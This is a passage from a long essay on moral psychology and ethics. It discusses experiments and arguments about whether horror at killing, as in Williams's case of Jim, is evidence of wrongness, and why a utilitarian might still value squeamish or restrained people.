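Suppose Ruth rejects 90% of the useless harms and 40% of the useful ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Martin also rejects 40% of the useful harms, but he rejects only 50% of the useless ones, so his U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.44. An ordinary set of dilemmas contains only useful harms, so Ruth and Martin would get the same score, even though she cares much more than he does about both the consequences (U) and the harm (D).

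Conway and Gawronski found that people with more empathic concern had a higher D, and that people who enjoy hard thinking had a higher U. A distracting task lowered U but not D. In 2018 Conway and other colleagues reported that antisocial traits were associated with a low D but not with a high U. If so, Bartels and Pizarro had mostly found people like Martin, who mind harming others less without caring more about the greater good.

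Quinlan and Cohen object that the method assumes much of what it is supposed to test. In the equations, someone who decides by consequences always picks the option with the better result. If Ruth tries to do the most good but gets the numbers wrong, the method records her as not having tried. The equations also leave out anyone who decides in a third way, such as asking what a kind person would do.

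### Real mice and real shocks

All these people said what they would do or approve of in hypothetical cases. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students in Ghent what looked like a real choice. Each student entered a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

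Of the students who imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the button alone, but only 16% of those who faced it did. This counts against the view that emotion makes people refuse, since a real mouse should arouse more emotion than an imaginary one. Students with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable but were no less likely to press the button, so they resembled the Jim who shoots and has nightmares more than the Jim who refuses. Psychopathic traits did not predict who pressed it either, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that those who pressed it acted out of genuine concern for the greater good.

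That may be too generous. According to Bostyn and colleagues, *What we say and what we do* (2012) found that people were also more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real than when it was imaginary. Perhaps people overestimate how far their scruples will restrain them, whether the reason for doing harm is good or bad. The mouse experiment also resembled the switch more than the footbridge, because the students redirected a shock that was coming anyway. Many of them also doubted that any mouse would get a shock. On average they were 55% certain that none would, but only 12 were completely certain, and leaving those 12 out did not change the results.

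Bostyn and colleagues also reported that students' answers to ten traditional dilemmas, given a week or two earlier, did not predict what they did with the button. Among students who only imagined the mice, the answers did predict what they said they would do. But the psychologists Evans and Brandt found no significant difference between the two groups in how well the answers predicted their choices. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and admitted that they had tested too few people to tell whether the groups differed. Greene and a colleague, Plunkett, scored the answers differently and found a weak link with what the students did, but Bostyn and Roets thought it too doubtful to rely on.

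Bostyn's group then ran a larger experiment with human victims, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). In it, 794 people had to choose whether two volunteers or one would get a real, painful shock. According to Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, the two would be shocked if the participant did nothing. To spare them, the participant had to walk up to the third volunteer, look him or her in the eye and press a button on that person's shoulder. This time, people's answers to traditional dilemmas modestly predicted what they did. The earlier claim that such answers hardly predict real behaviour therefore needs correcting, at least for choices like this one.

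Participants made much the same choices whether they were close to the volunteers or further away. If people held back mainly because they dislike hurting someone at close quarters, distance should have mattered more. But pressing a button on someone's shoulder doesn't feel much like stabbing him, so the experiment may not have aroused much action aversion.

Everyone faced the same choice twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Some who spared the single volunteer said that the other two at least had each other. Standard dilemma studies would have to class these people as utilitarians or deontologists, although neither reason is about refusing to do harm or counting who gets hurt. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* criticises trolley cases on similar grounds, because in them a person who stands by a principle acts exactly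 like someone who just does nothing.

One participant in Bostyn's experiment attributed the seating to fate and wanted no part in choosing "who was the victim". This is close to the "not through me" that Glover found in Solzhenitsyn. Williams would have wanted to know what further reason the participant had, which he could not have learned from a brain scan or a count of button presses.

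## Whether moral feelings are evidence about right and wrong

Experiments may explain why Jim recoils from the captain's offer, but they don't show whether recoiling gives him any reason to think that shooting the captive is wrong. Williams argued that calling Jim's horror squeamishness doesn't settle this either, unless Jim already thinks like a utilitarian. A utilitarian would do better with a debunking argument, which gives a reason to distrust a feeling because of how it came about. If the argument works, Jim loses some of his evidence that shooting is wrong, but he doesn't gain evidence that it is right.

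A feeling is evidence that an act is wrong if people have it more often about wrong acts than about acceptable ones. The odds that the act is wrong go up by this ratio:

how often wrong acts cause the feeling ÷ how often acceptable acts cause it

Suppose Jim thinks at first that an act is as likely to be wrong as not. If he feels horror at 80% of wrong acts and 20% of acceptable ones, the ratio of the two rates is 4, and his horror should raise his estimate from 50% to 80%. If he feels horror at 80% of both, the ratio is 1 and his estimate should stay at 50%. A debunker tries to show that the ratio is close to 1, but nobody can work it out without already knowing which acts are wrong.

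### Smart on hangovers from childhood

In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart argues roughly as follows:

1. Our feelings about particular cases come partly from traditional moral training, and partly from comparisons with cases that look similar but are really quite different.
2. Feelings with such origins deserve little trust.
3. The utilitarian principle rests on generalized benevolence, the wish that everyone should do well, which is simple and natural.
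4. So when a particular feeling conflicts with the principle, we should keep the principle.

Smart calls the effects of old training "hangovers". On this view, Jim would be reluctant to shoot a bound man because it looks like murder and he has learned to feel that way about murder, even though this man will die anyway and shooting him could save nineteen others.

Smart himself noticed a weakness in this argument. A man may approve of benevolence because his parents praised him for sharing his toys. If childhood training discredits his horror of killing, it also discredits his approval of utilitarianism. Saying that benevolence is natural does not help, since suspicion of strangers may also be natural, and Smart admits that it would be a fallacy to infer that an attitude is correct because it is natural.

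Smart's non-cognitivism, the view that basic moral principles express attitudes rather than report facts, makes the second premise harder to defend. Benevolence is also an attitude, so Smart can't say that it reveals a moral fact that Jim's horror doesn't. He can still say that some attitudes are inconsistent with each other. In his example, "Boo to snakes" is consistent with "Boo to reptiles" but not with "Hurrah for reptiles".

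Smart can still criticise a feeling that depends on a mistake. If Jim thought his refusal would lead the captain to spare everyone, learning the truth might change how he felt. But Jim may know all the facts, see exactly how his case differs from an ordinary murder, and still recoil. Smart can then only ask him to put his general attitude ahead of his particular one. In science an observation is usually more secure than the theory it tests, but Smart saw no reason to give particular moral feelings the same priority over general ones. Jim could reply that he sees no reason to put general ones first.

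A case devised by the philosopher H. J. McCloskey made Smart less confident. A sheriff can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man, and he has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. Smart accepted that a utilitarian must tell the sheriff to do it. McCloskey wrote that Smart was "happy" with this answer, but Smart protested that he wasn't, even in his most utilitarian moods. He was no happier with letting hundreds die painfully. He suspected that people have been morally conditioned in so many ways that no theory could fit all their attitudes. If so, the conflict between Jim's horror and his benevolence may just be between two things he cares about, and finding out where each came from won't tell him which to follow.

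### Singer on evolution

Peter Singer, a utilitarian best known for his writing on animals and world poverty, thinks that reason can support utilitarianism in a way that Smart thought impossible. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues from the switch and footbridge cases:

1. For most of our evolutionary history people lived in small groups, where they could only be violent at close quarters, by hitting or strangling someone, for instance.
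2. They evolved strong emotional reactions to that kind of violence, so the thought of pushing the stranger repels us and the thought of hitting the switch doesn't.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two centuries ago.
4. So these reactions give us no reason to judge the two cases differently.
5. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one comes from reason and not from an evolved reaction, so we can rely on it in both cases.

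Singer also draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, using two forms of contraception. They keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and come to no harm. Most respondents immediately said it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, recalled that the story ruled these out, and often ended by saying they just knew it was wrong. Singer concludes that the reasons they gave were not why they objected.

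The fifth step needs the most defence. Singer defends it by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have made us care about everybody equally. Natural selection favours animals that look after their relatives and return help they receive, but it hardly ever favours concern for a whole species. So Singer thinks the idea that everyone's good matters equally is probably a "rational intuition". He compares it to Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe.

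Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) explains why this may not be enough. A debunker argues that we should distrust a moral belief because evolution explains it and evolution doesn't tend to give us true moral beliefs. But that argument applies to every moral belief that evolution explains. These surely include the belief that pain is bad, since animals that didn't mind pain would soon have died out. Utilitarians need that belief. Sidgwick's axiom is that everyone's good counts equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Singer therefore needs a further judgement that death and suffering are bad, and evolution could explain that judgement at least as easily as it explains a horror of strangling people.

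Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, adds that humans presumably also evolved the ability to do mathematics, yet nobody distrusts arithmetic for that reason. One answer is that being right about numbers helped our ancestors survive. A man who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out was safer believing that one was still inside. Moral beliefs, by contrast, could have helped people cooperate whether or not the beliefs were true. Richard Joyce, a philosopher who argues this way, concludes that none of our moral beliefs is justified.

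Singer recognised this danger. He wrote that we must either separate the moral judgements that have a rational basis from those that come from evolution and culture, which he admitted would be hard, or accept moral scepticism. Berker thinks we can't separate them this way, because a judgement could have both a rational basis and an evolutionary history. Scepticism wouldn't help a utilitarian who wants Jim to shoot, because it would remove Jim's reason to save the nineteen as well as his reason not to kill the one.

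### Greene on emotional alarms

Greene and his colleagues had presented their first brain scans as purely descriptive, but he went further in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*. He distinguished alarm-like emotions, which make an act feel forbidden, from currency-like emotions, which help people weigh considerations against each other. He argued that alarm-like emotions produce most deontological judgements, and that philosophers then devise theories of rights to justify what they already feel.

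Greene illustrates this with a friend called Alice, who goes on many dates. She explains that one man was brilliant and another was self-absorbed. Then you notice that she has liked every man over six foot four and rejected all the others. You don't need to examine her remarks about wit and kindness one by one to suspect that they aren't her real reasons. Greene thinks deontologists are in a similar position. They have complicated theories that allow us to hit the switch but not to push the stranger, and "it just so happens" that only the push upsets people. His argument runs:

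1. An alarm-like emotion explains why people think it wrong to push the stranger.
2. This emotion responds to how "up close and personal" the harm is.
3. How close and personal a harm is has no moral importance.
4. So the judgement that pushing is wrong probably doesn't reflect a moral truth.

The comparison with Alice is strongest against philosophers who say their verdicts come from abstract principles. Jim has offered no theory of rights, so he has nothing to rationalize. But the argument from irrelevant factors could still apply to him if he recoils only because he would have to stand a few feet from the man he kills.

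Berker doubts the second premise. He borrows a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can push the tray to carry them to safety, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks that you may push, although killing someone with a tray is about as close and personal as shoving him off a bridge. Greene agreed that his first definition of a "personal" harm had failed. He and his colleagues later suggested that people object when the killer intends the harm and uses the force of his own muscles. But Berker points out that in that study, people who weren't sure that pushing the man would save the five were also more likely to condemn it. Such doubts are a good reason to think it wrong to push a man to his death.

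The third premise is a moral judgement, which no brain scan could establish. Singer and Greene both accept that they need such a premise. Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference in itself whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance, but he expects deontologists to deny that they are responding to anything so crude. If their feelings respond to something subtler, we will have to ask whether that matters morally. Deontologists can also say that consequentialists are the ones overlooking something important, such as the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another. This returns the two sides to their original dispute. Berker concludes that the neuroscience adds nothing to Greene's argument, which would be just as strong if he never mentioned that the reactions were emotional.

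This seems right about brain scans, but experiments on what people respond to can do more. Suppose researchers find that judges give black defendants longer sentences than white ones for the same crime. Nearly everyone agrees that a defendant's race shouldn't matter, but it takes a study to show that race is affecting the judges. Similarly, if Jim learned that he would readily kill the captive by pressing a button in another room, he might wonder whether he objected to killing the man or only to using a rifle. That would give him a reason to distrust his horror that doesn't depend on accepting utilitarianism.

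Dale and Gawronski report in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's account of the mind on empirical grounds. In 2024 Sackris and Dale argued that facts about the person deciding and the setting affect moral verdicts in ways that show we have little insight into how we make moral judgments or how we should make them. That is a reason for modesty about all moral verdicts, including the utilitarian's verdict that Jim should shoot.

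### Unfamiliar problems

In a 2014 article, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Quick emotional reactions are the automatic settings. They work well, he argued, only when trial and error has shaped them. We may fear snakes because of what happened to our distant ancestors, guns because of what we have picked up from our culture, and hot stoves because we have touched one. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, sets out the argument that Greene built on this:

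1. We should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it.
2. Many important moral problems, such as climate change and global terrorism, are unfamiliar.
3. Deontological judgements come from automatic reactions, and consequentialist judgements come from conscious reasoning.
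4. So we should trust consequentialist judgements more when a moral problem is unfamiliar.

Greene thought it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts were reliably good about unfamiliar moral problems. He also suggested that when two people know the same facts but disagree about what to do, at least one probably has misleading intuitions. Unless they can tell whose intuitions are wrong, both should be wary of their own.

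Dale objects that nobody can say how much experience makes a problem familiar. Greene treats learning to drive as unfamiliar, but a learner can already judge distances and read signs, and has been a passenger for years. If a little relevant experience is enough, driving is familiar, and so is almost everything else. But almost every problem is unfamiliar if a few new details are enough to make it so, since nobody faces exactly the same decision twice. Greene's definition also requires us to judge whether our experience of a problem is "inadequate". To do that, we would need to know whether the reactions it has given us are good ones, which is what the argument was supposed to tell us.

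The first premise has exceptions too. People can recognise a walking figure from a dozen moving points of light, although their ancestors never needed to. An automatic process may rely on a principle that also holds in untested situations.

Even if the argument works for climate change, it may not apply to Jim or George. Armed men have made cruel offers to bystanders for as long as there have been wars, so Jim's problem may be a familiar one. George's problem is newer, because chemical weapons are a modern invention. But George has long opposed them and can explain why, so his refusal seems to come more from conscious reasoning than from an automatic reaction.

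Peter Railton, in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), argues that emotions are part of a learning system that keeps revising its expectations, much as a foraging animal learns which places are worth returning to. He therefore rejects the view that intuitions are fixed. One of his examples is a defence lawyer whose feel for the courtroom, developed over years of practice, helps her win a murder trial. In reply to Haidt's story, he imagines the brother and sister playing Russian roulette for fun, surviving, and feeling closer afterwards. We would still say that they shouldn't have done it, even though no harm came of it. People who condemn the incest may likewise be responding to a risk that they can't put into words.

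The 2025 study *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* gives Railton some support. Participants faced a series of moral dilemmas and saw how each choice turned out. They came to rely less on whichever approach, following rules or weighing costs and benefits, had led to bad results.

But what people learn depends on the feedback they get. In the experiment, they could see whether a choice had turned out well. Outside a laboratory, much of the feedback is other people's approval or disapproval. If a slave-owner's son winces at a whipping, his father may laugh at him and his friends may think him soft. He will probably learn not to wince, and his feelings will then be well adapted to his society.

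### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) is about a boy from just such a society. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps a runaway slave, who is also called Jim, to escape down the Mississippi. As they get near the free states, Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he tells them the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do right, and he would have agreed with anyone who called him squeamish.

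Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, the Nazi organisation that carried out much of the genocide of the Jews. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler said that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together. He praised them for going through with the killing and, as he put it, staying decent, apart from a few cases of human weakness. He knew that mass murder could upset the men who did it, but he thought they should overcome the feeling, as Huck thought he should have overcome his.

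Both had sympathies that were better than their principles. Bennett concludes that we should check our principles against our sympathies, and that a principle may become impossible to hold once we feel what it leads to. But he doesn't think sympathy should always win. If a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor, sympathy alone would lead her to keep hold of him.

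A utilitarian can accept all this. Returning a man to slavery and murdering millions cause immense suffering, so in both cases sympathy and utilitarianism lead to the same conclusion. The cases of Huck and Himmler show that a strong feeling can be right when a respectable principle is wrong, but not that Jim's horror of killing should prevail over the principle of saving as many people as he can.

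Disgust has a worse record as evidence about right and wrong. Williams invented his prejudiced majority, but many real societies have punished gay people largely because others found them revolting. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who is a model for many deontologists, argued that masturbation is wrong because a man who does it uses himself merely as a means. Greene remarks that modern academics are less squeamish about sex, and that Kant's followers now explain away such conclusions while keeping the theory. He takes this as a sign that feelings were guiding the theory all along. The change in attitudes is also an example of people rightly giving up a feeling.

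Doctors can cure most people with a stubborn gut infection called *C. difficile* by giving them bacteria from a healthy person's stool. A patient may find the idea so revolting that she would rather stay ill, but her revulsion is no evidence that the treatment is wrong.

### How to recognise a trustworthy feeling

These cases give only partial support to the idea that we should trust sympathy and distrust disgust. Huck felt for the man on his raft, while the prejudiced majority were thinking about their own discomfort. But the mother at the doctor's is an exception, and people usually sympathise more with someone in front of them than with a stranger far away. The idea also assumes that what matters morally is how people fare, which is a large part of what utilitarians believe. It would not obviously give Jim a reason to refuse, since he can sympathise with all twenty captives.

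We might instead ask whether a feeling survives when a person learns the facts. A patient who finds out that the treatment is safe and comes in a capsule may stop minding it. This test doesn't assume any moral theory, and Jim's horror passes it, because he already knows what will happen if he refuses. But a racist's disgust can pass too, since he may be well informed and still feel it. Trustworthy feelings can also fail the test. A prison camp guard may lose his pity as he learns more about the place, simply because he has got used to it.

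We can also check a feeling against cases that both sides agree about. Utilitarians and their critics agree that it is almost always wrong to shoot a bound prisoner, so horror at doing so is very reliable. Disgust at minorities is very unreliable, because people feel it towards neighbours who are doing nothing wrong. We can make these checks without deciding what Jim should do, so this test seems better than the others.

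That record is hard to apply to Jim. In nearly all the agreed cases, the prisoner would have lived if nobody had shot him. Jim's captive will die even if Jim refuses to shoot him, and a utilitarian will say that horror has little or no record in such cases. Jim's defender can answer that the captive is still a bound man who has done nothing to deserve death, as in the agreed cases. How far the record applies depends on which of these facts matters more, and that is what they disagree about. The test also depends on who agrees about the cases. Himmler's generals could have checked their pity against cases they all agreed on, and would have found it unreliable.

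Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, draws on Williams's later work to distinguish showing that a disposition is valuable from showing that its judgements are true. This distinction counts against trusting moral feelings simply because they do people good. Proving that loyalty improves people's lives, for example, does not prove that a particular friend deserves it. Likewise, a horror of killing might do a great deal of good over Jim's lifetime and still mislead him about the captain's offer.

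## Why a utilitarian may want people to be squeamish

Someone who thinks Jim's horror of killing misleads him about the captain's offer may still be glad he feels that horror. Smart came to a similar view about McCloskey's sheriff, who can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man.

### The sheriff

Utilitarians usually reply first that the truth might come out and people would then lose confidence in the law. Smart thought this loss of confidence could be far worse than even hundreds of painful deaths. McCloskey designed his case to rule out this reply, and he argued that rule-utilitarians are no better off, since an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. Smart accepted that the sheriff ought to frame the man, but he hoped that no such case would ever arise. He pointed out that a utilitarian can consistently hope this, because injustice always causes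 misery and is at best the lesser of two evils.

But Smart added that we should probably dislike and fear a man who could hang an innocent person for the public good. The act would show "a toughness and lack of squeamishness which would make him a dangerous person". People are selfish as well as benevolent, and a man who can do this for the public may one day do it for his own benefit. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be, and to live among, people who are sometimes too squeamish to do the right act.

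Whether a utilitarian should prefer squeamish sheriffs depends on how often tough ones would frame somebody when they shouldn't. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sheriffs will at some time face a case like McCloskey's, in which framing one man would save 200 others. If all 1,000 are tough enough to do it, they save 199 lives on balance. But suppose that 50 of them also frame somebody when they shouldn't, because they misjudge the danger of a riot or want to win an election. If each of these framings leads to five deaths, counting the people whom the real murderer goes on to kill, 250 people die, and the country would do better with squeamish sheriffs unless fewer than 40 of the tough ones did this. Nobody has real figures, and Smart offered only an "untutored sociological observation" that utilitarians are more trustworthy than most people.

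### Sidgwick, Hare and Parfit

Smart's position sounds contradictory, because he says that the sheriff should frame the man and that we should be sorry to find the sheriff capable of it. The tension is partly resolved if praise and blame are separate acts with their own consequences, as Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If the sheriff's secret got out, a utilitarian might have good reason to condemn him publicly, even though his act saved hundreds of people.

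Sidgwick's point is about what to say once someone has acted, while R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) is also about how people should decide. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, and feel guilty or horrified at the thought of breaking them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to work out which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, and so needs only critical thinking. At the other extreme is a "prole" who can think only intuitively. Real people fall in between. They are least like archangels when they are frightened, hurried or tempted, and a sheriff with a mob outside his office is probably all three.

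Hare also answered critics who use stories like McCloskey's against utilitarianism. He argued that we acquired our horror of framing innocent people in a world where doing so nearly always causes great harm, so it isn't surprising that we still feel it when a philosopher invents a case without the usual harms.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined Clare, who can either give her own child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She loves her child, so she benefits him. If we judge acts by their consequences, she acts wrongly. But suppose parents who love their children do more good over their lives than parents who don't. Then it would be wrong for Clare to rid herself of her love. Parfit called her act "blameless wrongdoing" because it comes from motives she ought to keep.

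A squeamish sheriff who lets the riots happen could be a blameless wrongdoer, and so could Jim if he refuses to shoot. A utilitarian would still say that Jim should have shot. Williams observed that even utilitarians who think well of someone for finding such an act distasteful will call his distaste largely irrelevant to what he should do. But they would have less reason to tell Jim to get over his squeamishness, since they want him to have it the rest of the time.

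This excuse works only if Jim couldn't easily have had a better character. A person's horror of killing might be strong enough to stop him framing a man in secret, but give way when the captives themselves beg him to shoot. If people can learn to feel that way, Jim's horror is stronger than a utilitarian should want. If they can't, because a horror that gives way once will give way too often, then the nineteen deaths are among the harms that come with having people like Jim.

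### Williams's objections

Williams doubted that anyone can have such a disposition and also set it aside whenever a calculation goes against it. Smart had recommended spontaneity, and Williams argued that you can't be spontaneous while reassuring yourself that your spontaneity is all for the best. If a sheriff asks, whenever he feels horrified, whether his horror is useful in this case, he has already stopped letting it restrain him. Williams developed the objection against Hare in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). People with good dispositions value honesty and loyalty for their own sake, but at Hare's critical level they have to regard both as means of producing welfare.

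A utilitarian can reply that the sheriff shouldn't be checking his horror. He should do his critical thinking in calm moments, such as when he is deciding how to bring up his children, and accept that he will fail to frame the man in the one case where he ought to. People do seem able to do something like this. A father may read that children do better when their parents love them, agree, and go on loving his daughter for her own sake. But both his theory and his love give him reason to look after her, while the sheriff has to remain unable to frame the man even though he believes it would be right, which will be harder the surer he is of that belief.

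Williams also objected that a utilitarian may end up wanting people to give what the utilitarian regards as the wrong answer. He imagined a utilitarian government whose citizens are losing their enthusiasm for the theory. It sets up a reservation for people with Old Testament or magical beliefs, lets them live as they like, and secretly televises the worst results to everyone else. If the broadcasts revive the viewers' enthusiasm, that effect makes many of the acts on the reservation right by utilitarian standards. But the viewers have to think those acts wrong, and the people on the reservation think them right for reasons that a utilitarian rejects.

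Smart's squeamish neighbours are a less fanciful example. Smart could say that they need only be unable to frame an innocent man, whatever they believe about doing so. But if Williams was right that moral horror usually expresses a thought, most of them will believe that framing him would be wrong. If it turns out that hardly anyone should think like a utilitarian, Williams left open whether this would make the theory unacceptable or merely mean that no one ought to accept it.

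Many utilitarians would choose the second answer, because a true belief can do harm. A patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances, but that doesn't make her doctor's figures less accurate. Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone ought to believe some other theory, and he denied that this would show it to be false. Smart can't use this reply so easily, because as a non-cognitivist he treats utilitarianism as an attitude rather than a true belief. If nobody should have that attitude, it is hard to see what he could still defend.

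Williams's third objection is that a few people would have to know the utilitarian reasoning and keep it from the rest. If everyone in the sheriff's town knew that officials would frame an innocent man whenever it was useful, nobody would trust a conviction, and framing people would no longer calm a mob. Sidgwick accepted something close to this secrecy. He thought it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that people should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

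Smart had discussed utilitarians living in a society that believes in magic, who praise and blame people by local standards because challenging those standards would do more harm than good. These utilitarians reminded Williams of "colonial administrators, running a system of indirect rule". He argued that utilitarians who governed a population with other values would have to manipulate it, and would very probably need coercion to stay in power. He found the same lack of openness in Smart's account of blame. Blame works largely because people ask themselves whether they deserve it. A man who learns that his neighbours are blaming him only because it is useful is more likely to feel resentful than guilty. If he holds Smart's theory himself, it is hard to see how he could sincerely blame himself.

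One reply is that nobody has to belong to an elite, because each person can use both of Hare's levels of thinking at different times. A whole town could openly agree that its sheriff must never frame anybody, because sheriffs would abuse the power, and teach this reason in its schools. People often defend a total ban on torture by the police in the same way. This answers Williams's objection to the general disposition. But Smart also held that a sheriff with perfect evidence should secretly make an exception, and the town could not announce that exception without losing much of the benefit of its rule.

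### Politicians who find it hard

Williams wrote in *Politics and Moral Character* that politicians sometimes have to mislead people, break promises or make alliances with people they despise. He thought that a politician who always refused to do such things would probably achieve nothing, morally worthwhile or otherwise. But he wanted politicians to dislike doing them, because only people who are reluctant to do something morally disagreeable when it is really necessary "have much chance of not doing it when ...".

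He gave two reasons. One is that nobody is simply disposed to get it right every time. People's judgement depends on their habits of feeling and, in a group, on which doubts the members feel able to mention. Suppose a cabinet is considering a misleading statement about a war. If one minister is visibly uncomfortable, the others will have to explain why the statement is necessary. Without that discomfort, they may mislead the public next time merely to avoid a week of embarrassment.

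The other reason is that reluctance can be a correct response even to a necessary act. If you miss an appointment with a friend because you were saving a drowning child, your friend has no complaint once you explain. But someone a politician has deceived or bullied for a good cause may understand the explanation and still rightly feel wronged. Williams called this remaining wrong a moral cost. He thought it was especially likely in politics, where the possible benefits are so large that even a small chance of them can seem to justify violating someone's rights.

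A utilitarian can accept the first reason, which is close to what Smart said about the sheriff. He will find the second harder, because he has already counted the victim's suffering and sees nothing further to count against the act. He could say that politicians who feel they have wronged someone are more likely to apologise and pay compensation, so the feeling is useful. But that explains only the feeling's effects, whereas the politician who has it thinks that he really has wronged somebody.

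Williams asked for less squeamishness than Smart did. His politician feels disquiet but does what is necessary, whereas Smart's squeamish person sometimes can't do it. Williams's argument therefore supports a Jim who hesitates, shoots and is troubled afterwards, but gives little support to a Jim who refuses.

### Restraint and escalation

In Smart and Williams, Williams had given another reason to want people to hold back. A utilitarian always has to take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome, and an opponent who knows this can exploit it. If the captain learns that Jim will always choose the lesser evil, he can make Jim kill nineteen people by threatening to kill twenty.

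Williams was mainly concerned with conflicts in which each side responds to the other. Suppose a utilitarian president learns that the ruler of a neighbouring country is preparing an attack that would kill 50 people. She stops it with a raid that kills 10. The ruler now expects more raids and prepares an attack that would kill 200, which she stops with a raid that kills 80. He then prepares an attack that would kill 1,000, and she stops it with a raid that kills 400. Each raid kills fewer than half as many people as it saves, but together the raids kill 490 people, almost ten times as many as the first attack would have killed.

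Williams compared such conflicts to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players each make the best choice for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argued that conflict is more likely to stay limited if people have a settled disposition against striking first, even when severely provoked and even though restraint will sometimes have very bad results. He wanted people's responses to fall "firmly and reliably short" of what a utilitarian would do, but he was not recommending pacifism, which sets one fixed limit whatever the threat.

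Williams considered two utilitarian replies. The first is that such conflicts wouldn't arise if everybody were a utilitarian. He answered that the problem arises because some people are uncooperative, as they are in the real world. The second is that his argument is itself utilitarian, since it is about avoiding harm. He agreed, but said the argument then shows that utilitarians have good reason to want people who don't think like utilitarians.

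A more far-sighted president might also foresee the ruler's reactions and decide against the first raid. That would be better, but the ruler will feel safe only if he believes she will keep holding back when the next raid looks worthwhile. He has more reason to believe this of someone who recoils from striking first than of someone who recalculates each time. Competing AI companies might have a similar reason to want rivals whose restraint they can predict.

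Predictable restraint also has a disadvantage. If the ruler is arming because he is afraid, he may stop once he sees that she will never attack first, but if he wants to conquer her country, he can prepare at leisure. Williams's argument is therefore strongest for conflicts that both sides would rather avoid.

### Whom people trust

Smart only guessed that people would fear a man who could frame an innocent person. Psychologists have since tested a similar idea, mostly with the trust game. One player receives some money and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to return, so sending more is a sign of trust.

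Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told Americans how a partner had answered a moral dilemma before they decided how much to send. In the footbridge case, one partner said that killing is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. The other approved of pushing the stranger because it is better to save five lives than one. The researchers also used the switch case, a version of the footbridge case in which a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor, and a case about a soldier caught in a trap. The soldier's comrades can't free him, the enemy will torture him to death, and he begs his leader not to leave him to that fate. Players sent these shares of their money:

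| Dilemma | To a partner who rejected the killing | To a partner who approved of it |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the switch case was small enough to be due to chance. In the experiment with imaginary money, 80% of players said they preferred the partner who refused to push, as did 35% of those who thought there was nothing at all wrong with pushing.

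In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that you can't trust someone who takes a consequentialist position, because he might decide to break the rule in his dealings with you. People may also be judging warmth. According to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, they associate refusing the sacrifice with a warm personality and approving of it with a competent one.

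In the soldier's case, people trusted the partner who would do what the soldier seemed to want, although they rated the one who refused as more moral. This suggests that people do not simply trust whoever refuses to kill. Since the captives are begging Jim to accept, people might trust him more if he shoots. In another of the experiments, 292 people also learned whether their partner had found the footbridge decision easy or difficult. If a partner who approved of pushing had found it difficult, they judged him less harshly, much as Williams would have hoped, but did not send him significantly more money.

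Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, tested nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some read about leaders who supported or opposed sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Others read about leaders who wanted to send medicine or protective equipment wherever in the world it would do most good, or to keep it for their own citizens. On a seven-point scale, leaders who supported the sacrifice averaged 3.35 for trustworthiness, and those who opposed it averaged 4.95. But leaders who cared equally about foreigners averaged 4.51, higher than the 3.98 for those who put their own citizens first.

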